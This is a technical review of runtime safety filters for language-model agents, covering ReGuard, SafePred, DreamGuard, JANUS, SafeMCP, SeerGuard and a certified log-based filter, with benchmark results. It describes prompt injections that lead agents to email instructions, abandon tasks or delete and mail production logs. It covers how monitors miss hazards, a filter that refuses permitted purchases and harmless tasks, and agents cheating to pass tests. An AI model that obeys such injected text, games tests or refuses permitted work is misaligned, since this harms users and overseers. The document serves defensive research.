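The block-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate for all three agents because the simulation stopped before the car could crash. But cars with this guardrail reached the goal no more often than cars without one, and ReGuard had the highest success rate for every agent. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, even when that policy reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time by itself. LlamaGuard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often triggered the recovery policy after a crash had become unavoidable.

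The result is good evidence that the monitor and the fallback should be trained together, but weaker evidence against blocking tool calls, because those calls can usually be delayed.

### A shopping cart and a passenger's advice

The shopping test is closer to ordinary tool use. The agent may remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and must bring the total under $50. In one example, the cart held seven items costing $469.89. An unprotected Llama agent first removed the items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Even if it had used its two remaining removals on the most expensive items left, the total would have been $50.99, so the third removal made failure unavoidable two steps before checkout. The agent finished at $118.98, while ReGuard and GPT-4o each brought the total down to $40.94.

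ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight carts that Pandya and colleagues tested. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, and the three small Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to establish much, but the tie suggests that a capable general model may already be good enough for simple arithmetic constraints.

The test also departs from the paper's definition of the value function. The carts start over budget, so the worst margin is already negative, and by the strict definition no cart can be saved. The success rate depends only on the total at checkout. In many real tasks, temporary violations are also acceptable. A database, for example, may pass through states that would be unacceptable if they lasted.

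In the third test, the guardrail gives advice in full sentences to a simulated driver, which is another Llama model. One version of the driver does the opposite of what it is told unless the advice sounds urgent. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it judged dangerous, success with this contrary driver rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, and failures fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. With an ordinary driver, success rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. ReGuard intervened on 72.4 percent of steps with the contrary driver and 62.1 percent with the ordinary one.

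These figures show that training on outcomes can improve an action that works only by influencing another agent's decisions. They provide little evidence about forecasting, because the guardrail's prompt contained the correct steering choice and its task was to persuade the driver.

### What the training needs

The method needs a simulator that measures failure reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many domains lack one. The shopping filter trained for 80,000 iterations and the driving filter for 400,000. A company could not let a model learn by making that many deletions in its live database, so it would need a copy that realistically simulates both the data and the consequences of deleting it.

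The simulator must also detect failures, which is easy when they can be measured in money or distance. For the DELETE on the shop's database, the margin might count lost invoices, but the engineer would have to decide how many lost invoices are as bad as losing one loyal customer's account. In principle, the margin needs only the correct sign, so a yes-or-no judgement of the final state would be enough to define the safe set, but someone must make that judgement for every outcome that training produces. A trained filter also enforces one fixed specification, so a company with different rules would have to train another.

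Outcomes are easier to get from records of past runs. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) trains a critic on 7,636 steps from language-model agents' runs on question-answering tasks, with each run labelled as a success or a failure. The critic predicts failure well on tasks it was not trained on. But the labels record only how each run ended, so they don't show whether a better continuation could have saved a failed run. The failures are also wrong answers to questions, which differ from harmful actions.

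### A learned value can be wrong in either direction

The proof for the original filter relied on a correct simulation of the backup policy. A learned value offers no such proof, and Pandya and colleagues say that they give no formal guarantee of safety. In a control paper from November 2026, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao explain that errors in a learned value are dangerous because they can overestimate safety as readily as underestimate it, so a network can mark a rare unsafe situation as safe without warning. Robotics has methods for reasoning about such errors, but according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), nobody has yet systematically applied them to guardrails for language models.

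Hsu and colleagues measured how often the learned value falsely predicted success in simulated vehicles, by comparing it with what happened when the learned policy took control. The rate was 6.6 percent for one simple car and 7.9 percent for another. It was 20 percent for a lunar lander and 23.3 percent for a chase between two cars, both of which have more state variables. For the simple cars, they eliminated the false predictions by simulating the learned policy before each action and using the result instead of the learned value. This restores the guarantee but requires an accurate simulator at runtime, which the learned value was supposed to make unnecessary for tool calls.

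A calibrated threshold gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. In *conformal calibration*, engineers run the filter on hazardous actions kept out of training and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of these actions would pass. A new hazardous action then has at most that chance of passing, provided it comes from the same distribution as the examples. This condition is hard to meet if agents, tools and tasks keep changing.

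### When the representation leaves out the danger

More training cannot help if the filter's input lacks the information needed to tell whether a situation is safe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) demonstrated this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot that heats a pan of wax. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax got too hot. A version that used colour and infrared cameras succeeded in all 20 trials. With only the colour camera, which does not measure temperature, the filter failed in 85 percent of them.

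In a second experiment, the robot tipped an opaque bottle of rice. The model with only a camera could recognise a spill, but it could not tell beforehand whether the bottle was full or empty. It predicted a less than 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. A gate without access to the shop's deletion rules has much the same problem, because it lacks information it needs to predict the outcome.

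Missing information can also make a filter refuse too much, as in the tradeoff that Wan and colleagues proved. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how often a filter must treat a safe action as though no recovery were possible. They label an action hazardous if the backup policy would fail after it. They then sort recorded actions into *cells*, so that each cell contains similar actions taken in similar latent states. If a filter makes one decision per cell and must allow no recorded hazard, it has to refuse every cell that contains one. With $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazardous ones in cell $j$, the smallest possible share of safe actions refused is

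$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

They call this share the *overlap*. A high overlap means the latent state does not separate safe actions from hazardous ones. The overlap also depends on cell size, so it is more useful for comparing representations than as an absolute measure.

The evidence comes from a control task, not from language-model agents. A planner pushes a simulated ball through a maze, and a randomly placed block appears only in the camera images. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of building the filter: a classifier on top of the planner's existing world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2 percent of hazards.

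| Basis of the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that passed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 37 percent of its runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 percent with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6 percent and 1 percent. With the other two filters, at most 1 percent of runs ended with the ball hitting a wall, but the filters often stopped the ball permanently.

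All three filters met the 2 percent target on average, but the first accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused. Its world model received images of the block, but its latent state did not retain that information. To test this, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished 86 percent. A filter can therefore meet an average guarantee even if it hardly ever detects one kind of hazard.

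The latent state accounts for only some of the needless refusals. The way the classifier learns also contributes, since a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused about 26 percent of safe actions at the same setting.

ReGuard most resembles the design with the separate encoder, because it is a second model that learns from safety outcomes while the main agent stays unchanged. It is unknown whether the advantage carries over from images of a maze to text. A comparable test for agents would run the same DELETE on pairs of databases that differ only in the one configuration line that determines whether the command does harm.

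## Using a language model as the simulator

ReGuard learned the consequences of actions by trying them hundreds of thousands of times in a simulator. A pretrained language model may be able to predict what a command will do without having run it, because its training data included a great deal of text about how software behaves. Several groups have therefore used a language model as the dynamics model of a safety filter, so engineers don't have to write down the dynamics themselves.

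The idea began as a way to make web agents more successful. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, asked language models which of two similar pages would follow an action. The models were right only about 55 percent of the time, so the team trained a separate world model for their WMA agent. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, argued that pretrained models already have enough knowledge to predict the results of actions. Their WebDreamer agent used GPT-4o to predict the result of each candidate action, which raised task success on one benchmark from 17.6 to 23.6 percent.

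### How SafePred checks an action

In February 2026, Chen, Liao and colleagues applied this kind of lookahead to safety in *SAFEPRED*. Their filter, SafePred, protects agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In their opening example, an agent gets a Python project running by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses, which breaks the package manager and other services that relied on the old version. A guardrail that judges only the current step would probably pass the change as a routine upgrade.

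Before the agent starts, a language model turns the operator's safety documents into a list of rules and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. The filter then works as follows at each step.

1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
2. For each action, the filter gives a language model the current screen as text, the action, the user's request, the rules, the agent's plan and its most recent steps (up to seven in the experiments).
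3. The model writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, stall it or create obstacles, and whether those obstacles could be undone.
4. The model lists the rules that the action would break, and a scoring rule turns the list into a risk score $r_t(a)$.
5. If any action has $r_t(a) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold, the agent executes one of those actions.
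6. If none does, the model explains what would go wrong and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

SafePred uses a single prompt to produce the predictions, the list of broken rules and the advice. In one case, an agent has to set tab stops in a document that contains a planted request for the user's login details. The agent proposes to email the task's instructions to the address in the document. SafePred predicts that the email will be sent, finds that this would break two rules and rejects the action. On its next attempt, the agent opens the formatting menu instead.

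The threshold in the worked cases is 0.7. Every rejected action scores 0.8, whether it breaks one rule or two, and every accepted action scores 0. In these cases, the score is therefore effectively a yes-or-no verdict and, unlike Pandya and colleagues' margin, does not measure how close the agent is to harm.

SafePred also differs from the original filter by not simulating a recovery after the proposed action. It prompts the language model about irreversible changes but rejects only actions that break a written rule. Its fallback is another proposal from the same agent, and the published algorithm does not specify what happens when the last attempt fails.

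Because of its general rule about serving the task, SafePred rejects unproductive actions as well as unsafe ones. It rejected one agent's harmless but pointless attempt to click the same bookmark button again. Another agent was supposed to indent some code, but planted text on the screen told it to stop working immediately. When the agent obeyed and declared the task a failure, SafePred rejected the action and sent it back to the code. SafePred may therefore treat halting as a violation, whereas Baheri and Wei's filter treats it as the safe choice.

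### One jump instead of many steps

A language model could also forecast many steps ahead by *rollout*, predicting the next screen, picking a likely next action, predicting the screen after that, and so on. Chen and colleagues avoid this because errors build up. If a model predicted each step correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row right only 35 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues had already found that looking one step ahead worked best for WebDreamer. A rollout also cannot include an attack planted on a page the agent has not opened.

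SafePred's long-term prediction therefore skips the intermediate screens and describes only the eventual effect on the task. ReGuard's safety value also reduces the future to one judgement, but that value came from measured outcomes, while SafePred's prediction comes from what the model learned in pretraining. Skipping the intermediate steps avoids compounding errors, but it leaves no step-by-step predictions to compare with what happens.

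Such a model could probably warn that the DELETE on the shop's database might also delete the invoices, since it is common knowledge that deleting a record can delete others linked to it. To predict whether it would, the model would still need the shop's own deletion rules in its prompt.

### Results on desktop and web tasks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks with *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker plants in content the agent will read. GPT-4o controlled the computer, and a larger model, Qwen3-Max, made the forecasts. The most useful comparison is with HarmonyGuard, which also used Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard checks the agent's output against written rules and gives corrective feedback, but it doesn't forecast what the agent's actions will do.

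| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

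SafePred had the best result in every column, but its lead over HarmonyGuard was much larger in completing tasks than in following rules. The percentages are based on 100 tasks on OS-Harm and 84 on WASP. On WASP, SafePred followed the rules in four more tasks than HarmonyGuard and completed 18 more.

When the guardrails only labelled the steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, SafePred was 90.6 percent accurate and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. Forecasting therefore seems to have helped little in recognising unsafe actions. The advice and revised plans may explain more of the gain, especially for an agent as weak as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A current agent may need less of that help.

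The setting also favoured the filter. The team took the safety rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the rules already covered the sort of harm being tested. HarmonyGuard and the agent with rules in its prompt had a similar advantage, which makes the comparison fairer. But a company would have to write its own rules without knowing which accidents to expect.

The results also depended on the model that made the forecasts. Another strong model did about as well as Qwen3-Max, with 98 percent compliance and 38 percent success on OS-Harm. With four weaker models, compliance was between 92 and 94 percent, and success was between 19 and 24 percent, which is about what the agent achieved with no filter. According to Chen and colleagues, weak models often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous. One of the four was SafePred-8B, a small model that they had trained on about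 1,500 forecasts by larger models. Those forecasts came from OS-Harm itself, so even training on the test's own tasks did not raise success by much.

### The long-term result, recalculated

SafePred is mainly meant to catch harm that appears late, so Chen and colleagues divided the OS-Harm tasks into those with short-term risks and those with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text or cheating to pass tests when writing code. They report a success rate of 35.0 percent on the long-term tasks with SafePred, against 22.7 percent with no guardrail.

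The first figure, 35.0 percent, cannot be right, because the paper lists 44 long-term tasks and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. It matches the success rate for all 100 tasks, so somebody probably copied the overall result into the wrong table.

The correct figure follows from the paper's other figures. SafePred completed 35 of the 100 tasks overall and 42.9 percent of the 56 short-term tasks, which is 24, so it completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0 percent. For each of the other guardrails, the printed percentages convert to whole numbers of tasks that add up to the overall total.

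| Guardrail | Short-term tasks completed (of 56) | Long-term tasks completed (of 44) | Long-term tasks that followed the rules (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 41 |
| General safety prompt | 15 | 1 | 44 |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 9 | 8 | 41 |
| HarmonyGuard | 21 | 3 | 41 |
| SafePred | 24 | 11 | 44 |

On long-term tasks, the agent with SafePred completed one more task than the unprotected agent and followed the rules in three more. With the general safety prompt, the agent also complied fully but completed only one task. SafePred's advantage over the other guardrails is that it made the agent comply without preventing it from working. There is little evidence that SafePred helped the agent finish long-term tasks it would otherwise have failed.

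The same correction applies to the test in which the team removed parts of SafePred. Without the long-term prediction, the agent completed 10 of the 44 tasks and followed the rules in 41, the same as with no guardrail. With it, the agent completed one more task and followed the rules in three more. This is consistent with forecasting being helpful, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms, which makes the method's main claim hard to test.

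### Predicting numbers instead of words

SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per OS-Harm task and roughly tripled the average latency. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by predicting a latent state instead of a written description. A frozen language model encodes the agent's observations and actions as numbers, and a small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the task. Given a proposed action, the recurrent network predicts the next latent state and computes two scores from it, one for immediate harm and one for danger that is building up.

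Training the second score requires labels for steps that do no harm themselves but lead towards it. A step that comes $d$ steps before the first harmful one, up to a limit, receives the label

$$y = e^{-(d-1)/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ controls how quickly the label shrinks with distance. The step just before the harm gets a label of 1, and earlier steps get less. During use, the filter averages this score over recent steps, so that several weak signs can add up to an intervention.

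DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per call on average. When Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on the same benchmarks, it took 7 to 19 seconds. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of slowly accumulating risks, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 percent of unsafe runs with a false alarm rate of 3.7 percent, while SafePred flagged 37.0 percent with a false alarm rate of 44.4 percent. The comparison disadvantages SafePred because the test used recorded runs, in which an agent cannot follow advice or revise a plan.

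The comparison on SafetyDrift also favours DreamGuard because its training runs came from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection test it was not trained on, its false alarm rate was 29.4 percent. Its thresholds come from conformal calibration on safe SafetyDrift runs, so they are meant to limit false alarms rather than missed harms, and that limit may not hold on other tasks. Neither the agent nor a human reviewer can tell from a latent prediction what would have gone wrong.

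### Training a forecast to be useful

A model can be good at predicting the next screen and still be bad at recognising danger in it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found this with phone apps in *SeerGuard*, where they compared an ordinary vision-language model with a version that other researchers had trained to predict the next screen. The trained version was slightly better at answering yes-or-no questions about what would appear next (71.4 percent correct against 70.2 percent) but worse at recognising risky runs (an F1 score of 0.59 against 0.67). The team's own model, trained on both screen changes and safety labels, scored 76.2 percent and 0.72.

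*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains the forecast specifically to help the safety judgement. In the paper's example, an agent has set up a graphics program that depends on the current video driver. For a later task, the agent plans to install a newer driver that no longer supports the program. The guard can foresee the problem only if it connects the update to the earlier setup.

For training, language models acted out tasks as user, agent and tools, and another model, GPT-5.5, labelled 75,180 partial runs and summarised what happened next in each. The guard model, Vanguard, reads a partial run, writes a forecast $S$, and then judges whether the run is safe with that forecast in view. The reward for a forecast is

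$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda u.$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}(S, s)$ measures how well the forecast agrees with the summary $s$ of what happened, and $u$ is the average reward for the safety judgements that Vanguard makes with that forecast. Only accuracy counts when $\lambda = 0$ and only usefulness when $\lambda = 1$; the team used $\lambda = 0.5$.

With the guard, attacks or other unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 7.1 percent of cases across four benchmarks, compared with 39.7 percent without it. The table below compares different versions of the training to show what the forecasts contribute. The figures are averages over three of the benchmarks, and the last column covers harmless tasks from AgentDojo.

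| Version of the guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Given the true future instead of a forecast | 5.2% | 68.0% |
| Trained to forecast but judging without a forecast | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| No training in forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for accuracy | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for usefulness | 12.9% | 39.2% |

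Compared with no forecasting training, training for accuracy alone hardly reduced attacks, and the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks. Training for usefulness alone also worked poorly, perhaps because it doesn't require forecasts to describe what would really happen. Training for both worked much better than training for either alone. Replacing Vanguard's forecasts with the actual outcomes reduced successful attacks by only two more percentage points, so most of the remaining failures were errors in judgement, not prediction.

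These tests are better evidence for forecasting than SafePred's because they change the forecast while keeping most of the guard the same. However, Xiong and colleagues report results on harmless tasks for only one benchmark. They report none for LPS-Bench, which tests planning over long tasks and showed the largest improvement, from 84.2 to 7.5 percent. A guard that blocked everything would have scored zero on LPS-Bench, so the improvement doesn't show whether the guard still allows harmless tasks.

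### Removing tools or refusing the task

A filter can also use its forecast to change which tools the agent is offered next. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the filter on a server that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. When the agent requests a tool call, the filter predicts the state that will follow and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. If the state is unsafe, the filter blocks the call. Otherwise it lets the call run and leaves out of the next list any tools that could cause serious harm from the new state. For example, an agent that has logged in as an administrator might no longer be offered a tool for disabling the firewall, and would have to open just the one port it needs.

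In the formal version, $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ contains failures and the states in which every available action is certain to lead to one. The filter should offer only the actions

$$\Phi^*(s) = \{\, a : P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, a) = 0 \,\},$$

where $s'$ is the state after action $a$. This resembles the maximal safe set behind ReGuard, applied to a list of tools. Wang and colleagues state that at least one such action exists whenever the current state is not itself unsafe. That is true if outcomes are certain, but not if they are partly random. Suppose the only available action has a 50 percent chance of causing a failure and otherwise ends the task safely. The state does not count as unsafe, because failure is not certain, yet no action passes the test. The filter would then have nothing to offer, and it has no backup policy for this case.

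Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP with GPT-4o on ToolEmu, a benchmark of tasks in which an agent may cause harm by accident. The safety rate rose from 42 to 99 percent, while the rate of useful task completion fell from 25 to 22 percent. Two other guardrails did worse: AgentMonitor reached 81 percent safety with the same 22 percent completion, and RL-Guard reached 89 percent safety with 9 percent completion. However, a language model generates the tools' replies in ToolEmu, and SafeMCP's training used tools from the same benchmark. The result therefore shows that one language model can learn to predict the tool replies another generates, which is easier than predicting how a real database will respond. On a benchmark that SafeMCP had not trained on, the safety score rose from 31.2 to 77.6 percent.

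SeerGuard takes the opposite approach and ends the task as soon as it predicts harm. It first screens the user's instruction. Then, before each tap or swipe, it describes the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. Yu and colleagues tested it on 150 risky and 100 harmless phone tasks. They summarise the main results in scores that combine two rates, such as

$$0.8 \times (\text{risky tasks completed}) + 0.2 \times (\text{harmless tasks refused}).$$

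The paper reports each score under several weights, so the underlying rates can be recovered. For GPT-5.1 with the filter, the score is 0.145 with these weights and 0.173 with equal weights. Solving the two equations shows that the agent completed 13 percent of risky tasks and refused 22 percent of harmless ones. The same calculation for the other agents and scores gives the following rates before and after adding SeerGuard.

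| Agent | Risky tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also stopped the two stronger agents from completing about a quarter of the harmless tasks. A pilot would probably switch off a collision avoidance system that intervened needlessly this often. Yu and colleagues write that the filter involves "relatively less loss" on harmless tasks. Most of the combined scores give more weight to safety, which makes that loss easy to overlook.

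One of their training examples suggests a cause. The user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent proposes to press the checkout button. The example correctly predicts that the payment page will open, but it labels the action an unsafe, unauthorised purchase even though the user asked for the shirt.

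## Certifying a small abstract model from logs

SafePred, JANUS and SeerGuard give no limit on how often their forecasts will be wrong. Baheri and Wei derive such a limit by reducing the agent's environment to a few facts that matter for safety. Their filter tracks these facts, and they use logs of past runs to work out how each kind of tool call changes them. From this they calculate an upper bound on the probability that any agent using the filter will do irreversible harm during a task.

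*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of existing runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. Baheri and Wei's bound covers a whole task, but the engineer has to set the maximum number of calls in advance, and Baheri and Wei allowed at most 16 in their tests.

### From a transcript to a table

The engineer starts by choosing *predicates*, yes-or-no statements about the situation. In Baheri and Wei's main example, a simulated file system, four predicates record whether the agent is in the protected production directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call elsewhere. Their values form the *state abstraction*, a short list of facts used in place of the full state of the agent and its environment. Four predicates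 give 16 abstract states, however long the transcript becomes.

The actions are types of tool call instead of exact commands. The file system has six: read, write, delete, send, chmod (which changes permissions) and HALT, which hands control to a human. The dynamics model is a table with one row for each of the 96 state-action pairs (16 states times six action types). Each row gives the probability of each possible next abstract state.

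A call's type must also depend on its arguments if they affect safety. The shop's engineer would have to assign different types to the DELETE with `<` and the same DELETE with `>`, or add a predicate that records whether any matching customers are still active.

Some abstract states mean that irreversible harm has happened, and these are *absorbing*: once the system enters one, it stays there. HALT leads to another absorbing state, which Baheri and Wei assume to be safe. The filter is a list of permitted call types for each abstract state, and HALT is on every list. At runtime the gate works out the current facts and looks up the list, without simulating anything.

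### How much an unseen harm counts

The natural estimate of each probability is the share of logged calls that had that result. But agents react to results, and may repeat a call until it works, so the number of times a row appears in the logs depends on the results being measured. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a quota for each row before looking at any data. They use exactly that many results, in order, and discard the rest. If a row falls short of its quota, they assume that any of its possible results, including harm, might be certain. A company that already has its logs cannot set the quota after counting them, so they recommend reserving some data or using a bound that holds at every sample size.

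They then surround each row's estimate with a *confidence set*, which contains all the probabilities that the data cannot reasonably exclude. Its radius is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^k - 2)\, m}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the quota, $k$ is the number of possible results, $m$ is the number of rows, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that at least one set misses the truth. The radius limits the total difference between the true and estimated probabilities, added up over all results.

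With 4,000 samples, two possible results, 96 rows and a 5 percent error probability, the fraction inside the logarithm is $2 \times 96 / 0.05 = 3{,}840$, and the radius is about 0.064. Moving probability from one result to the other changes both entries by the same amount, so at most half the radius can move. A harm that never occurred in 4,000 logged calls therefore counts as having a probability of up to 0.032 at that step.

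The logs cannot show which results are possible. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build similar filters from simulator data and point out that a count of zero never proves that a transition cannot happen. They assume either that the possible transitions are already known or that each one has a known minimum probability. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a filter from a fixed dataset and also assume that the possible transitions are known.

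Baheri and Wei ask the engineer to list the possible results of each call. Including results that cannot occur only loosens the bound, but omitting one that can occur breaks the guarantee. If the shop's engineer did not know that deleting a customer might also delete invoices, the list would not include "invoices lost", and no amount of data on harmless calls would reveal the omission.

### The worst agent in the worst plausible environment

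The bound comes from working backwards, as in the laptop example, but with the opposite attitude to the agent. ReGuard's value function assumes that the agent does its best to avoid failure. Baheri and Wei assume that it does its worst, and that the environment is as unhelpful as the data allow. Let $W_k(s)$ be the highest probability of harm within the next $k$ calls from state $s$. It is always 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is also 0 in every other state. Otherwise

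$$W_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \ \max_{q \in C(s,a)} \ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, W_{k-1}(s').$$

The first maximum picks the most dangerous call on the permitted list $D(s)$. The second picks the most dangerous probabilities $q$ in the confidence set $C(s,a)$.

Suppose the agent may repeat a call whose only possible results are harm and no change, and the logs contain 4,000 harmless results. The worst-case risk is 3.2 percent for one call, about 6.3 percent for two ($0.032 + 0.968 \times 0.032$), and about 28 percent for ten. If the company accepts a risk of 5 percent per task, the filter has to forbid this call whenever the agent has two or more steps left. To allow it ten times, the company would need about 158,000 results for that row.

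Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a different kind of confidence set that would need far less data here, with a separate interval around each transition's probability. With the same 5 percent error spread over 192 transitions (two for each row), their formula limits the probability of a harm never seen in 4,000 samples to about 0.002, or roughly 2 percent over ten calls. This takes less data because the limit on an unseen result shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, while Baheri and Wei's radius shrinks only in inverse proportion to its square root. Baheri and Wei's fixed quota would probably make the narrower interval valid for logs too, at least if their first assumption below holds, but they did not try it.

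The theorem covers every agent that can act only through the permitted lists, including one that remembers the whole transcript, acts at random or tries to do harm. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the collection of the logs, every such agent's probability of causing harm is at most the calculated bound.

The theorem rests on four assumptions. The first is the *Markov* assumption that, once the current facts and the type of call are known, the rest of the transcript does not help predict which facts will hold next. Harm must be permanent, so that the filter cannot count on repairing it. HALT must always be available and lead to safety. The environment must respond to a call the same way whichever agent makes it. The lists of possible results must also be complete, which is in effect a fifth assumption.

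The error probability $\delta$ in the guarantee applies once, to the logs, while the risk budget applies to each task separately. If the logs are misleading, the bound may be wrong for every task that relies on them. Even if the bound is correct, a worst-case agent with a 5 percent risk per task would almost certainly do harm at least once in 100 tasks. A shop that deletes records every day would want a much smaller budget. But to limit the probability of an unseen harm to 1 in 10,000 at a single call, the formula requires more than 400 million results for that row. In practice, a filter with a strict budget would have to forbid nearly every call whose list of possible results includes irreversible harm.

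Many permitted lists can meet a given budget. A list that permits only HALT always meets it, but then the agent can do nothing. Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything and remove one call type in one state at a time until the bound is low enough. They favour removals that greatly reduce the risk but barely hinder a competent agent, and they try to keep the goal reachable. The result may not be the least restrictive filter. They can use the same logs to choose the lists and to certify them, because the confidence sets describe the environment and are valid for any choice of lists.

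### A grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite corner without entering a block of nine cells in the middle, and each move had a 16 percent chance of slipping. With 12,000 logged runs and a budget of 10 percent, the filter's certified risk was 7.2 percent, while the true risk with the worst possible agent was 0.9 percent. They repeated the procedure with 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the bound every time.

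The caution reduced what the agent could do. The filter forbade 50.5 percent of the pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5 percent if Baheri and Wei could have used the samples they discarded. For the same filter, the bound tightened from 18.9 percent with 3,000 logged runs to 2.3 percent with 120,000.

In the file system, the agent's task was to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change in production. An agent could do harm in two ways. It could give itself write permission in production without confirmation and then write or delete, or it could delete files elsewhere and then send something out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that did neither, so they contained no example of harm. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and tested each against an agent trying to do harm.

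| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile agent | Pairs forbidden (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Certified only for the agent in the logs | 0% (for that agent) | 100% | 0 |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 77 |
| Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4 |

The first filter treated results missing from its logs as impossible, so it certified zero risk, but the hostile agent did harm on every run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in simulated games and a media-streaming task. With small or moderate numbers of samples, filters that treated their estimates as exact often missed the required level of safety, while those that used confidence sets met it. But with very few samples, the confidence sets were too wide to build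 a useful filter.

A competent agent succeeded 99 percent of the time behind each of the five filters, so the table gives little indication of how much the extra restrictions would lower success on other tasks. With a radius of about 0.064, a permitted call that listed harm as a possible result would usually have added around 3 percent to the certified risk. That risk rounds to zero, so the listed results of the permitted calls must hardly ever have led to harm. This suggests that the lists, which the engineers had written, contributed at least as much to safety as the 4,000 logged runs.

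Baheri and Wei then tested the filter on language models without refitting it. The seven controllers were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings, and the scripted agent. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The table lists the five controllers for which they report full results. "Random" marks the setting with more variation in the model's output.

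| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
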